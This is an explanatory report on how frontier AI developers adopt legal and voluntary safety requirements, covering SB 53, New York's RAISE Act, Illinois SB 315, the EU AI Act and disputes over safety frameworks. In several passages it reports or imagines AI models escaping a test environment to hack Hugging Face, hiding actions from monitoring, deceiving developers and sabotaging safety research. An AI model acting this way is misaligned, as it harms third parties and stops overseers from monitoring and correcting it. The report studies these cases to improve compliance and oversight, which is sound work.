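# How regulators and AI developers put new safety requirements into practice

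## What it means to adopt a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a duty to do something for the sake of safety. A legislature can impose one by law, or a company can take one on by signing a code or publishing its own policy. An organisation has adopted a requirement once its people routinely carry out the duty and keep doing so. This can happen years after the requirement is announced, and some requirements are never adopted.

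The newest AI safety requirements fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer as one that trains, or has begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All three reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above the computing threshold at a handful in 2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

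### What a safety framework is

Most of these requirements centre on a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

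A typical framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer picks a kind of harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm markedly more likely. It then tests each model against the threshold. The developer promises to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, and to hold back the release or stop development if those safeguards are not good enough. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR reviewed, had two such thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat counted as High, and OpenAI promised not to deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat counted as Critical and needed safeguards even during development.

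METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and their contents vary a good deal. All twelve described safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven stated an intention to test models in ways that bring out their full abilities.

California has since made the framework a legal duty. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Act lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, but mostly leaves the developer to decide what to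 do about each. Promises that were voluntary in 2024 became enforceable in 2026, when the state gained the power to penalise a developer for departing from its own framework.

Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this design "trust but verify" in their paper of the same name. Because the companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to devise the practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. People disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides for.

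### The main requirements in December 2026

California was the first of the three states to act. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains who must do what under the act, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares it with related laws. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

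The European Union started with a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A Code of Practice, which providers may sign, sets out one way to meet these duties. The oldest of the five arrangements is a set of promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

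| Requirement | Who must do what | From when | Who supervises | Source and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and comply with it; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General sues for penalties | AGORA, text of 2025; The Paypers, November 2026 |
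| EU, AI Act duties for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | All providers document their models; providers of models with systemic risk also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents; signing the Code is voluntary | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act as adopted in 2024; METR, December 2025, for the Code |
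| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers publish model reports and report incidents; large ones also register and publish a framework | 1 January 2027 | A new office, DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General enforces | National Law Review, November 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers file disclosure statements, publish a framework and hire independent auditors every year; frontier developers report incidents | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | The state emergency management agency receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | Hunton, July 2026 |
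| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks | May 2024; four of the twenty joined later | No supervising body | METR, December 2025 |

The sources for the EU and Seoul rows are older than the rest, so readers should check for later changes before relying on those rows.

The state laws overlap so heavily that developers have begun to treat them as one. Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three. Congress could still change this. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there was still no comprehensive federal statute. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which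 is most of what the three laws contain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the bill, though she had not released the full wording by late November.

### Routines, as described and as performed

A written safety requirement has little effect unless it becomes part of an organisation's routines. Routines are repeated patterns of work that several people carry out together, such as approving a training run or handling an incident report, and organisations do most of their work through them.

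*Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two sides of a routine. The ostensive side is the pattern as people understand and describe it, and the performative side is what particular people do on a given day. The routine consists of both. People use the description to guide their actions and to explain them afterwards, and their actions gradually change the description. A written procedure is separate from both sides and may not match either well.

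In an invented but ordinary case, a developer's staff are asked how they test a model before release. They would say that the evaluation team gets the finished model two weeks before release, runs a fixed set of tests and sends the results to a review group, which decides whether to release the model. But once, in March, the team got a nearly finished model four days before release. One test would not run, so the team lead reused a result from the previous version and mentioned this in a message to one reviewer. Everyone involved would still sincerely give the standard description.

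New safety requirements usually begin as changes to the written procedure, because that is the part a policy team can edit. Someone adds a step and announces it, and to senior managers the organisation appears to have changed. Whether it has changed depends on how staff carry out the procedure the next several times, and on what newcomers learn from watching them.

### The stages of adoption

It helps to break adoption into stages, mainly so that one can point to the place where a requirement got stuck.

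1. Announced: a legislature passes the law, or a company signs the code or publishes the policy.
2. Interpreted: people inside the company decide what the words oblige them to do, for which models and by when.
3. Assigned: a named person, the owner, answers for the duty being carried out.
4. Performed: staff do the work on real models, including the one whose release is running late.
5. Checked: someone other than the people who did the work compares it with the requirement.
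6. Retained: the work goes on after attention has moved elsewhere and the people who set it up have left.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the safety framework it publishes, apparently because publishing is the easy part. The Seoul promises show that a company can commit to a requirement well before it completes even the first step, which in this case was to publish a framework. Twenty companies had made the promises by December 2025, when METR found twelve published frameworks, so at least eight had not yet published the framework they had promised.

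Adopting a safety requirement includes interpreting it, a step that is easy to overlook because a published rule looks finished. For example, two lawyers' summaries of the same Illinois statute disagree about when its duties to protect whistleblowers begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts it a year later. A developer that relies on the wrong summary will either miss a legal duty for a year or rush to meet a deadline that does not exist. SB 53 goes further by explicitly leaving some interpretation to developers, who must decide for themselves when they have modified a model enough to owe the public a new report.

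Organisations do not go through the stages in order. A check often turns up a case that nobody had thought about, which sends people back to interpretation. Practice can also come before the rule. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. Those companies were already doing at least part of what the law required, and the open questions were about checking and retention.

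### Two ways to fall short

A requirement can fail in two quite different ways, and people who want to fix one often apply the remedy for the other.

A policy–practice gap occurs when an organisation does not do what its policy says. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. A competitor launches early, so the developer brings its own release forward, and the evaluation is not ready in time. The managers reason that the new model is much like the last one and release it on the basis of the old results, while the published policy stays the same.

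John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of this gap in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and offices because the outside world expects them, whether or not they help with the work. When the rules conflict with the work, the organisation keeps both by separating them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The organisation continues to display its formal structure, managers avoid inspecting too closely, and people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing what the documents say. This can happen without anyone lying; in the example, each manager could sincerely believe that the promise was still being kept in spirit.

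On this account, decoupling lasts where nobody inspects, and the lack of inspection is the main complaint about SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the Act largely supports the objection. Developers must send reports to the state and may not make materially false statements about their compliance, but the Act does not require anyone to audit them. The two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026 do not require developers to hire one either (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

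A means–ends gap is harder to see. The organisation follows its policy, but the policy does not produce the safety it was meant to. Suppose the same developer now runs its weapons test on every model, on time and with full records, as it promised. The test gives the model one attempt at each written question and no outside tools. The model scores below the threshold and goes on sale. Customers then connect it to search and laboratory software and let it try a problem fifty times, and it can now do what the test was supposed to rule out. Only seven of METR's twelve frameworks stated an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, so a company without that commitment could run a test like this one and still comply fully with its framework.

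Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell named this second gap, between means and ends, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that outside pressure for accountability had pushed organisations to bring practice into line with policy, and that the gap between means and ends had become the more common and consequential problem. Where an organisation monitors an activity whose link to its purpose is hard to observe, they expected its internal structure to grow more complicated and the organisation to reform itself continually and often divert resources from its core goals. Their argument rests on a review of research on other kinds of organisation, so it does not show how common the gap is among AI developers. But AI safety testing closely fits the condition they describe, because the absence of a catastrophe does not show whether testing helped prevent one.

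Stricter enforcement is a sensible answer to a policy–practice gap, but with a means–ends gap it only makes companies more punctual in running a test that does not work. The American state laws mainly address the policy–practice gap. SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, and the Illinois audits will examine whether developers comply with theirs, so an auditor could in principle pass the company with the weak weapons test. Both laws require developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess whether their safeguards work, but SB 53 sets no standard for those assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would go further. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading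 AI Safety Standards* (2026). California has not yet made these proposals law.

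## Turning a rule into decisions, owners and deadlines

To comply with SB 53, a developer has to turn each duty in the Act into a task for its staff. For every clause, someone has to work out what event triggers it, what the company must decide before acting, who decides, what the deadline is, and what record would later prove that the company complied. The decisions are the hardest part. For instance, a developer has 30 days to publish a "material" change to its safety framework, but has to judge for itself which changes are material.

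The table breaks down the Act's duties for developers, using the text that AGORA reproduces. The Act sets the triggers and deadlines but leaves staffing to the developer, so the owners are suggestions, as are most of the records. Duties marked "large" apply only to large frontier developers, and the rest apply to every frontier developer.

| Duty | Trigger | What someone must decide | Suggested owner | Deadline | Record |
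|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a framework (large) | Training a frontier model, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | What to promise on each of the ten required subjects | Head of safety | Continuous since January 2026 | Dated text; a list matching each promise to a team and its results |
| Review the framework (large) | The passing of a year | Whether it needs updating | Head of compliance | At least once a year | Signed note, even if nothing changed |
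| Publish changes (large) | A material modification | Whether the change is material | General counsel | 30 days | Old and new texts; published justification |
| Publish a transparency report (large developers add summaries of their risk assessments) | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Whether the modification is substantial; whether a trial with outsiders counts as deployment | Launch manager | At or before deployment | Time-stamped report and the assessments behind it |
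| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use (large) | An assessment of that risk | What to include; whether to set a different schedule | Head of safety | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule notified in writing | Filing receipt; letter setting the schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Discovering one | Whether the event meets the definition; when discovery happened | Head of incident response | 15 days | Log of times; report and any amendments |
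| Disclose urgent danger | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Which authority to tell | Incident lead on call | 24 hours | Call log and written follow-up |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about compliance with the framework | Whether the evidence supports it | Head of communications | Before speaking | Evidence file for each claim |
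| Justify redactions | Removing material from a required publication | Whether a permitted ground applies, such as trade secrets | General counsel | At publication | Full text, kept for five years |
| Protect whistleblowers and notify them of their rights | Employing people who handle the risk of critical incidents | Which employees those are | Head of personnel | Notice always on display, or sent every year | Copies of notices; signed acknowledgements |
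| Run an anonymous reporting channel (large) | An employee's disclosure | How to investigate, and who must stay out of it | Someone outside the safety team | Monthly update to the employee; quarterly report to officers and directors | Case log; minutes |

A large developer that violates its own safety framework, fails to publish or report as required, or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine if they fail in their duties to report incidents and publish a short report with each model.

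Whoever does this work should read the definitions as well as the duties, because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. For reports to the state, tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if someone dies or is injured. In the whistleblower section, property damage is enough. The whistleblower definition helps determine which employees are protected, so a company that copied the reporting definition into its personnel policy would define that group too narrowly.

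Each requirement should have one person as its owner, but published frameworks tend to be vague about who that is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, makes a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance in the United States. It lists seven offices and groups that may propose changes to the framework and puts the legal department in charge of that process. It does not identify anyone responsible for filing incident reports on time. OpenAI may well assign someone in its internal procedures, but outsiders have no way to tell.

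Records matter most when an outsider demands them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A developer that had kept the last column of the table up to date would have better records to send.

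### When do the fifteen days start?

Suppose an engineer notices on day 0 that a model has hidden some of its actions from the company's monitoring. She reports it, a team investigates, and on day 9 the company confirms that this was a critical safety incident. The report is due on day 15 if the company discovered the incident when the engineer noticed it, or on day 24 if the company discovered it only on confirming it.

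The Act does not settle which date starts the reporting period. A developer must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", but the Act neither defines discovery nor specifies whose knowledge counts. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the reporting portal, but its guidance page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, only lists what developers and the public can file. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee used another starting point, the incident itself, but the enacted text is binding and refers to discovery.

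There is a reasonable argument for day 24. Deception by a model is a critical safety incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and on day 0 nobody knows whether it does. The report must also explain why the incident qualifies, which the company can hardly do before investigating.

The arguments for a day 15 deadline are stronger. The Act lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, which suggests that legislators expected first reports to be incomplete. They also declared timely reporting essential and instructed that the Act be read liberally to achieve its purposes. Under the reading that sets a later deadline, a company could postpone its own deadline by investigating slowly.

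A developer should therefore plan for day 15. It can count from the first internal report, decide by about day 10 whether the event might qualify, and file what it knows by day 15 even if it is still investigating. Filing early has fairly little downside, since these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The developer should also log when someone first noticed the event, when the incident team heard of it and when it reached its conclusion. If it relies on the later date, it will need that log to show that it spent the nine days investigating in good faith.

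Under its framework, OpenAI commits to triaging an incident, investigating it, analysing whether the law requires a report, and reporting "within the required deadlines". The framework doesn't specify when those deadlines start. A team that follows these steps in order could use up most of the 15 days before anyone considers the deadline. The 24-hour duty leaves even less time, so the person on call needs the authority to make that disclosure without waiting for a committee.

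The Hugging Face attack shows how much a company may have to decide before any reporting deadline starts to run. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, because the Act covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In fact, the Act can also cover deception that subverts a developer's controls, even if no one is injured. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only where the evaluation aims to elicit the deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Someone therefore had to decide two questions without obvious answers: whether the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

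Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If "discovery" starts the clock only when a company actually knows of an incident, a developer with worse monitoring gets a later deadline.

### One framework or two

A company that already has a safety policy must choose whether to use it to comply with a new law or write a separate document. Anthropic wrote a separate one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and published it shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its existing Responsible Scaling Policy was a detailed set of conditional promises, including one to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly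 thinner and objects that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher wrote as a critic, for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

The best reason to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the legally required framework is that SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, however ambitious it was. A company that puts an experimental promise in the legal document risks a fine if the promise proves unworkable, so its lawyers will advise it to promise less. It can instead put ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and revise them as testing improves. The legal definitions may also fit the company's own work badly. OpenAI, which keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains that the older document may define catastrophic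 risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds.

The case for combining a company's voluntary policy and its legally required framework into a single document is that the state can penalise the company only for breaking the framework. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy when the company dropped it in February 2026. With a single document, Anthropic could still have dropped the promise, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, but it would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. That requirement is useful, but much weaker than a binding promise.

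The law still applies to a voluntary document that a developer keeps separate from the required one. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. Bonta's suit, which relies on California's general law against unfair competition, also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

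A developer that keeps both a legal document and a working policy risks staff working from one and forgetting the other. It should keep a table that matches each promise in the legal document to a test, a threshold and a published result in the working policy, and have someone check the table before every release.

### Four disputes over wording

In the four disputes below, the Midas Project accused three companies of falling short of their own frameworks or, in OpenAI's case, of breaking the law. The Midas Project is a campaign group and has a stake in finding violations. The published accounts mention no ruling by a court or regulator.

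The first accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Its safety report on the model said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its experts' opinion, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

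Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was perfectly clear. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher quotes the disputed sentence of the framework, so their accounts do not settle who read it correctly. The timing counts against OpenAI. If OpenAI found its own rule ambiguous, it could have amended the rule before releasing the model. Instead, it announced the narrower reading alongside a release that depended on it. According to Gallagher, OpenAI conceded in the safety report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

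Google's dispute in the same month was over when an updated model needs new tests. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with separate safety documentation, seven days after the Deep Think update. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

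That inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the two scores compare a reasoning mode with a standard model, so they do not isolate what the update changed. Still, Google's first reply is hard to reconcile with its own wording, which depends on how much performance improves, regardless of the underlying model. The second reply is better, provided the evaluations came before the launch, because the quoted commitment was to run evaluations, not to publish them. SB 53 does require a published report on a substantially modified frontier model, but Google decides for itself what counts as substantial.

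xAI's rule contained a number, which ought to have left less to argue about. Its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification, as Gallagher reports it, was that the model was for coding and so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher's account of the rule mentions no exception for coding models, and Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when people use it to act on its own, as coding models often do. On that account xAI has the weakest of the four replies. The release came months before SB 53 took effect, however, so xAI cannot have broken that law with it. The number had fixed how bad a result would block a release, and the company still found room to argue about which models it applied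 to.

By September 2026 OpenAI had a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the dispute over its GPT-6 Astra model grew out of the gap between that document and the company's older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each except manipulation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model released since May, including Astra. The company had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains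 the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The newer framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. The company promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. The missing tier may hardly matter for cyber offence, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which describes that level in terms close to tier 3.

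OpenAI's handling of loss-of-control risk is harder to defend. OpenAI states in the same framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, with their results, no later than the day it deploys the model. If the Midas Project is right about what OpenAI published, the company either did not assess this risk or did not publish the summary of its assessment. OpenAI may instead have published the results somewhere other than the safety reports the Midas Project examined, in which case it could settle the dispute by pointing to them.

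### Do companies' readings become the law?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when organisations interpret the laws that regulate them. She focused mainly on American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers responded with visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm until they seemed the normal way to obey the law. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had by then done much to define what the law required of them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity and explained it most fully in *Working Law* (2016).

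SB 53 fits the beginning of this account even better than civil rights law did. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Legislators took the safety framework from existing industry practice, and the bill requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Companies that agree on a weak practice could therefore lower the standard that all of them cite.

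The disputes are also consistent with the next step, in which companies act on their own interpretations of the rules. In each case, the developer released the model before outsiders objected. There is less evidence that these interpretations are spreading between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted a separate compliance document within about half a year, but their disputes over wording had little in common.

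Companies also shape the law openly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it. The company wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, pointed out that such rules would cost smaller competitors more, though he thought they might also be necessary. Legislators can see and refuse ordinary lobbying like this, whereas Edelman was concerned about changes in a law's meaning that no legislature votes on.

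Her argument depends on its last step, that courts and regulators accept the companies' interpretations, which has not happened here. After the GPT-5.3-Codex release, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When a regulator stays silent, the company's interpretation stands in practice, but a court can still reject it.

Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's policies and public assurances as evidence against the company, whereas Edelman's judges counted an employer's policies in its favour. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over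 Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case could end without a judge deciding what SB 53 means by "discovering" an incident or complying with a framework.

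## Building the requirement into existing work

When a launch is close, people easily drop a duty that has a separate document and meeting, so the owner of a new requirement does better to attach it to work that staff already do. To do this, the owner finds the routine that the requirement affects, chooses how to change it, tries the change on a few cases, trains the people involved and decides in advance who may grant exceptions.

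The developer that promised to run a biological-weapons test on each new model before release can serve as an example again.

### Finding the routine

Most safety requirements at a frontier developer affect one of three routines: approving a training run, evaluating a model or reviewing a release. For the promise in the example, the owner has to change two routines, the one for giving models to the evaluators and the one for deciding on release. The company must keep the promise before release, and there won't be time for a test that takes weeks if the evaluators first see the model at the release review.

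Staff will sincerely describe the standard routine even when the last launch went differently, so the owner should trace the last three releases through messages and test logs. The owner should find out when the evaluators got the model, which version they got, who read the results, and what anyone would have done about a bad one. If nobody can answer that last question, the company has no step at which a test result can stop a release, and adding another test won't fix that.

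The word "release" can also lead the requirement's owner to add a check at the wrong stage. Staff may use a model internally for weeks before customers get it, and SB 53 covers the risks from that use too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and seven experts grade AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use "rather than after". A check at the public launch would be too late for this, so it has to happen when staff first get access.

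### An added step, a changed default or an automatic gate

Someone has to remember to do an added step. In the example, the company adds a line to its launch checklist where the head of evaluation confirms that the weapons test ran on the model it is about to release.

Changing the default makes the safe action happen unless someone prevents it. For example, the system that stores new versions of a model could start the weapons test automatically, so anyone who wanted to skip the test would have to cancel it.

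A gate is a point that work cannot pass until it meets a stated condition. Software can enforce some gates automatically. For example, a deployment system could block a model's release to customers until it has a passing test result for that exact version.

| | Added step | Changed default | Automatic gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to create; takes staff time at every release | Some engineering; computing time for tests on versions that nobody releases | Most engineering and upkeep; delays when the gate blocks a release by mistake |
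| Ease of evasion | Easy: someone ticks the box without doing the work | Harder: someone must cancel the test, which leaves a trace | Hard to skip quietly, but people can use an override, claim the model is exempt or weaken the test |
| Dependence on memory | High | Low | Low, though someone must update the gate when the tests change |
| Suits | Questions of judgement | Tests that run the same way every time | Conditions that software can check |

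These ratings follow from how each form works, and a company's own tools could change them. A developer that releases every model through one deployment system can add a gate with fairly little work. If five teams each release models in their own way, the developer would have to build five gates or first merge the five release processes.

The main weakness of an automatic gate is that it checks only what software can read, such as whether a result exists and falls below a set number. It cannot detect whether the testers gave the model one attempt at each question or fifty, so it closes a policy–practice gap but not a means–ends gap. A gate also does not determine which models it applies to. If xAI had enforced its limit on dishonesty with an automatic gate, it could still have exempted its coding model, but someone would have had to record the exemption before the launch.

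For the weapons test, the developer should probably combine all three. The test would start by default, a gate would block any version without a result, and a reviewer would judge from the result whether the testing was good enough. The review is still an added step, and most of the evidence from other fields is about added steps.

### One checklist, two very different results

Hospitals around the world have added the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist as a step in surgery. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

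*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% of 3,733 to 0.8% of 3,955, and the share who had a serious complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale, requiring hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals during the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

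The two groups of hospitals introduced the checklist very differently. Each of the eight pilot hospitals had management support and a local investigator to lead the work. Haynes and colleagues first measured each hospital's existing practice and told the local investigator where the hospital fell short. The hospitals then adapted the checklist to their own way of working and introduced it in one to four operating rooms, over a period of a week to a month. The lead researchers visited every site. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme or education, but the province did not require team training, and more than a third of the hospitals started in April 2010.

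Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. They measured their own compliance, often by having a nurse record whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial that accompanied the study, as The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* recounts. Urbach and colleagues themselves cited a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Even in the successful pilot, only 56.7% of patients received all six of the safety measures that trained data collectors tracked, up from 34.2%.

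Poor use of the checklist may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also differed in ways unrelated to how hospitals introduced it. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the pilot, so Ontario had far fewer deaths to prevent. In the four pilot hospitals in high-income countries, which make the fairest comparison, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, and that fall could also be due to chance. Neither study had a control group, and pilot teams may have worked better because they knew researchers were watching them.

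The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario. The result's margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which makes a halving, as in the pilot, very unlikely. Scotland's national roll-out went better. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of Scottish hospitals between 2000 and 2014 that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the checklist itself.

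For an owner at an AI developer, a high completion rate on a launch checklist is weak evidence that reviews are done properly if the people who fill in the checklist also report the rate. The owner needs to watch some of the reviews, or at least read what the reviewers wrote.

### What English intensive-care units did with Michigan's programme

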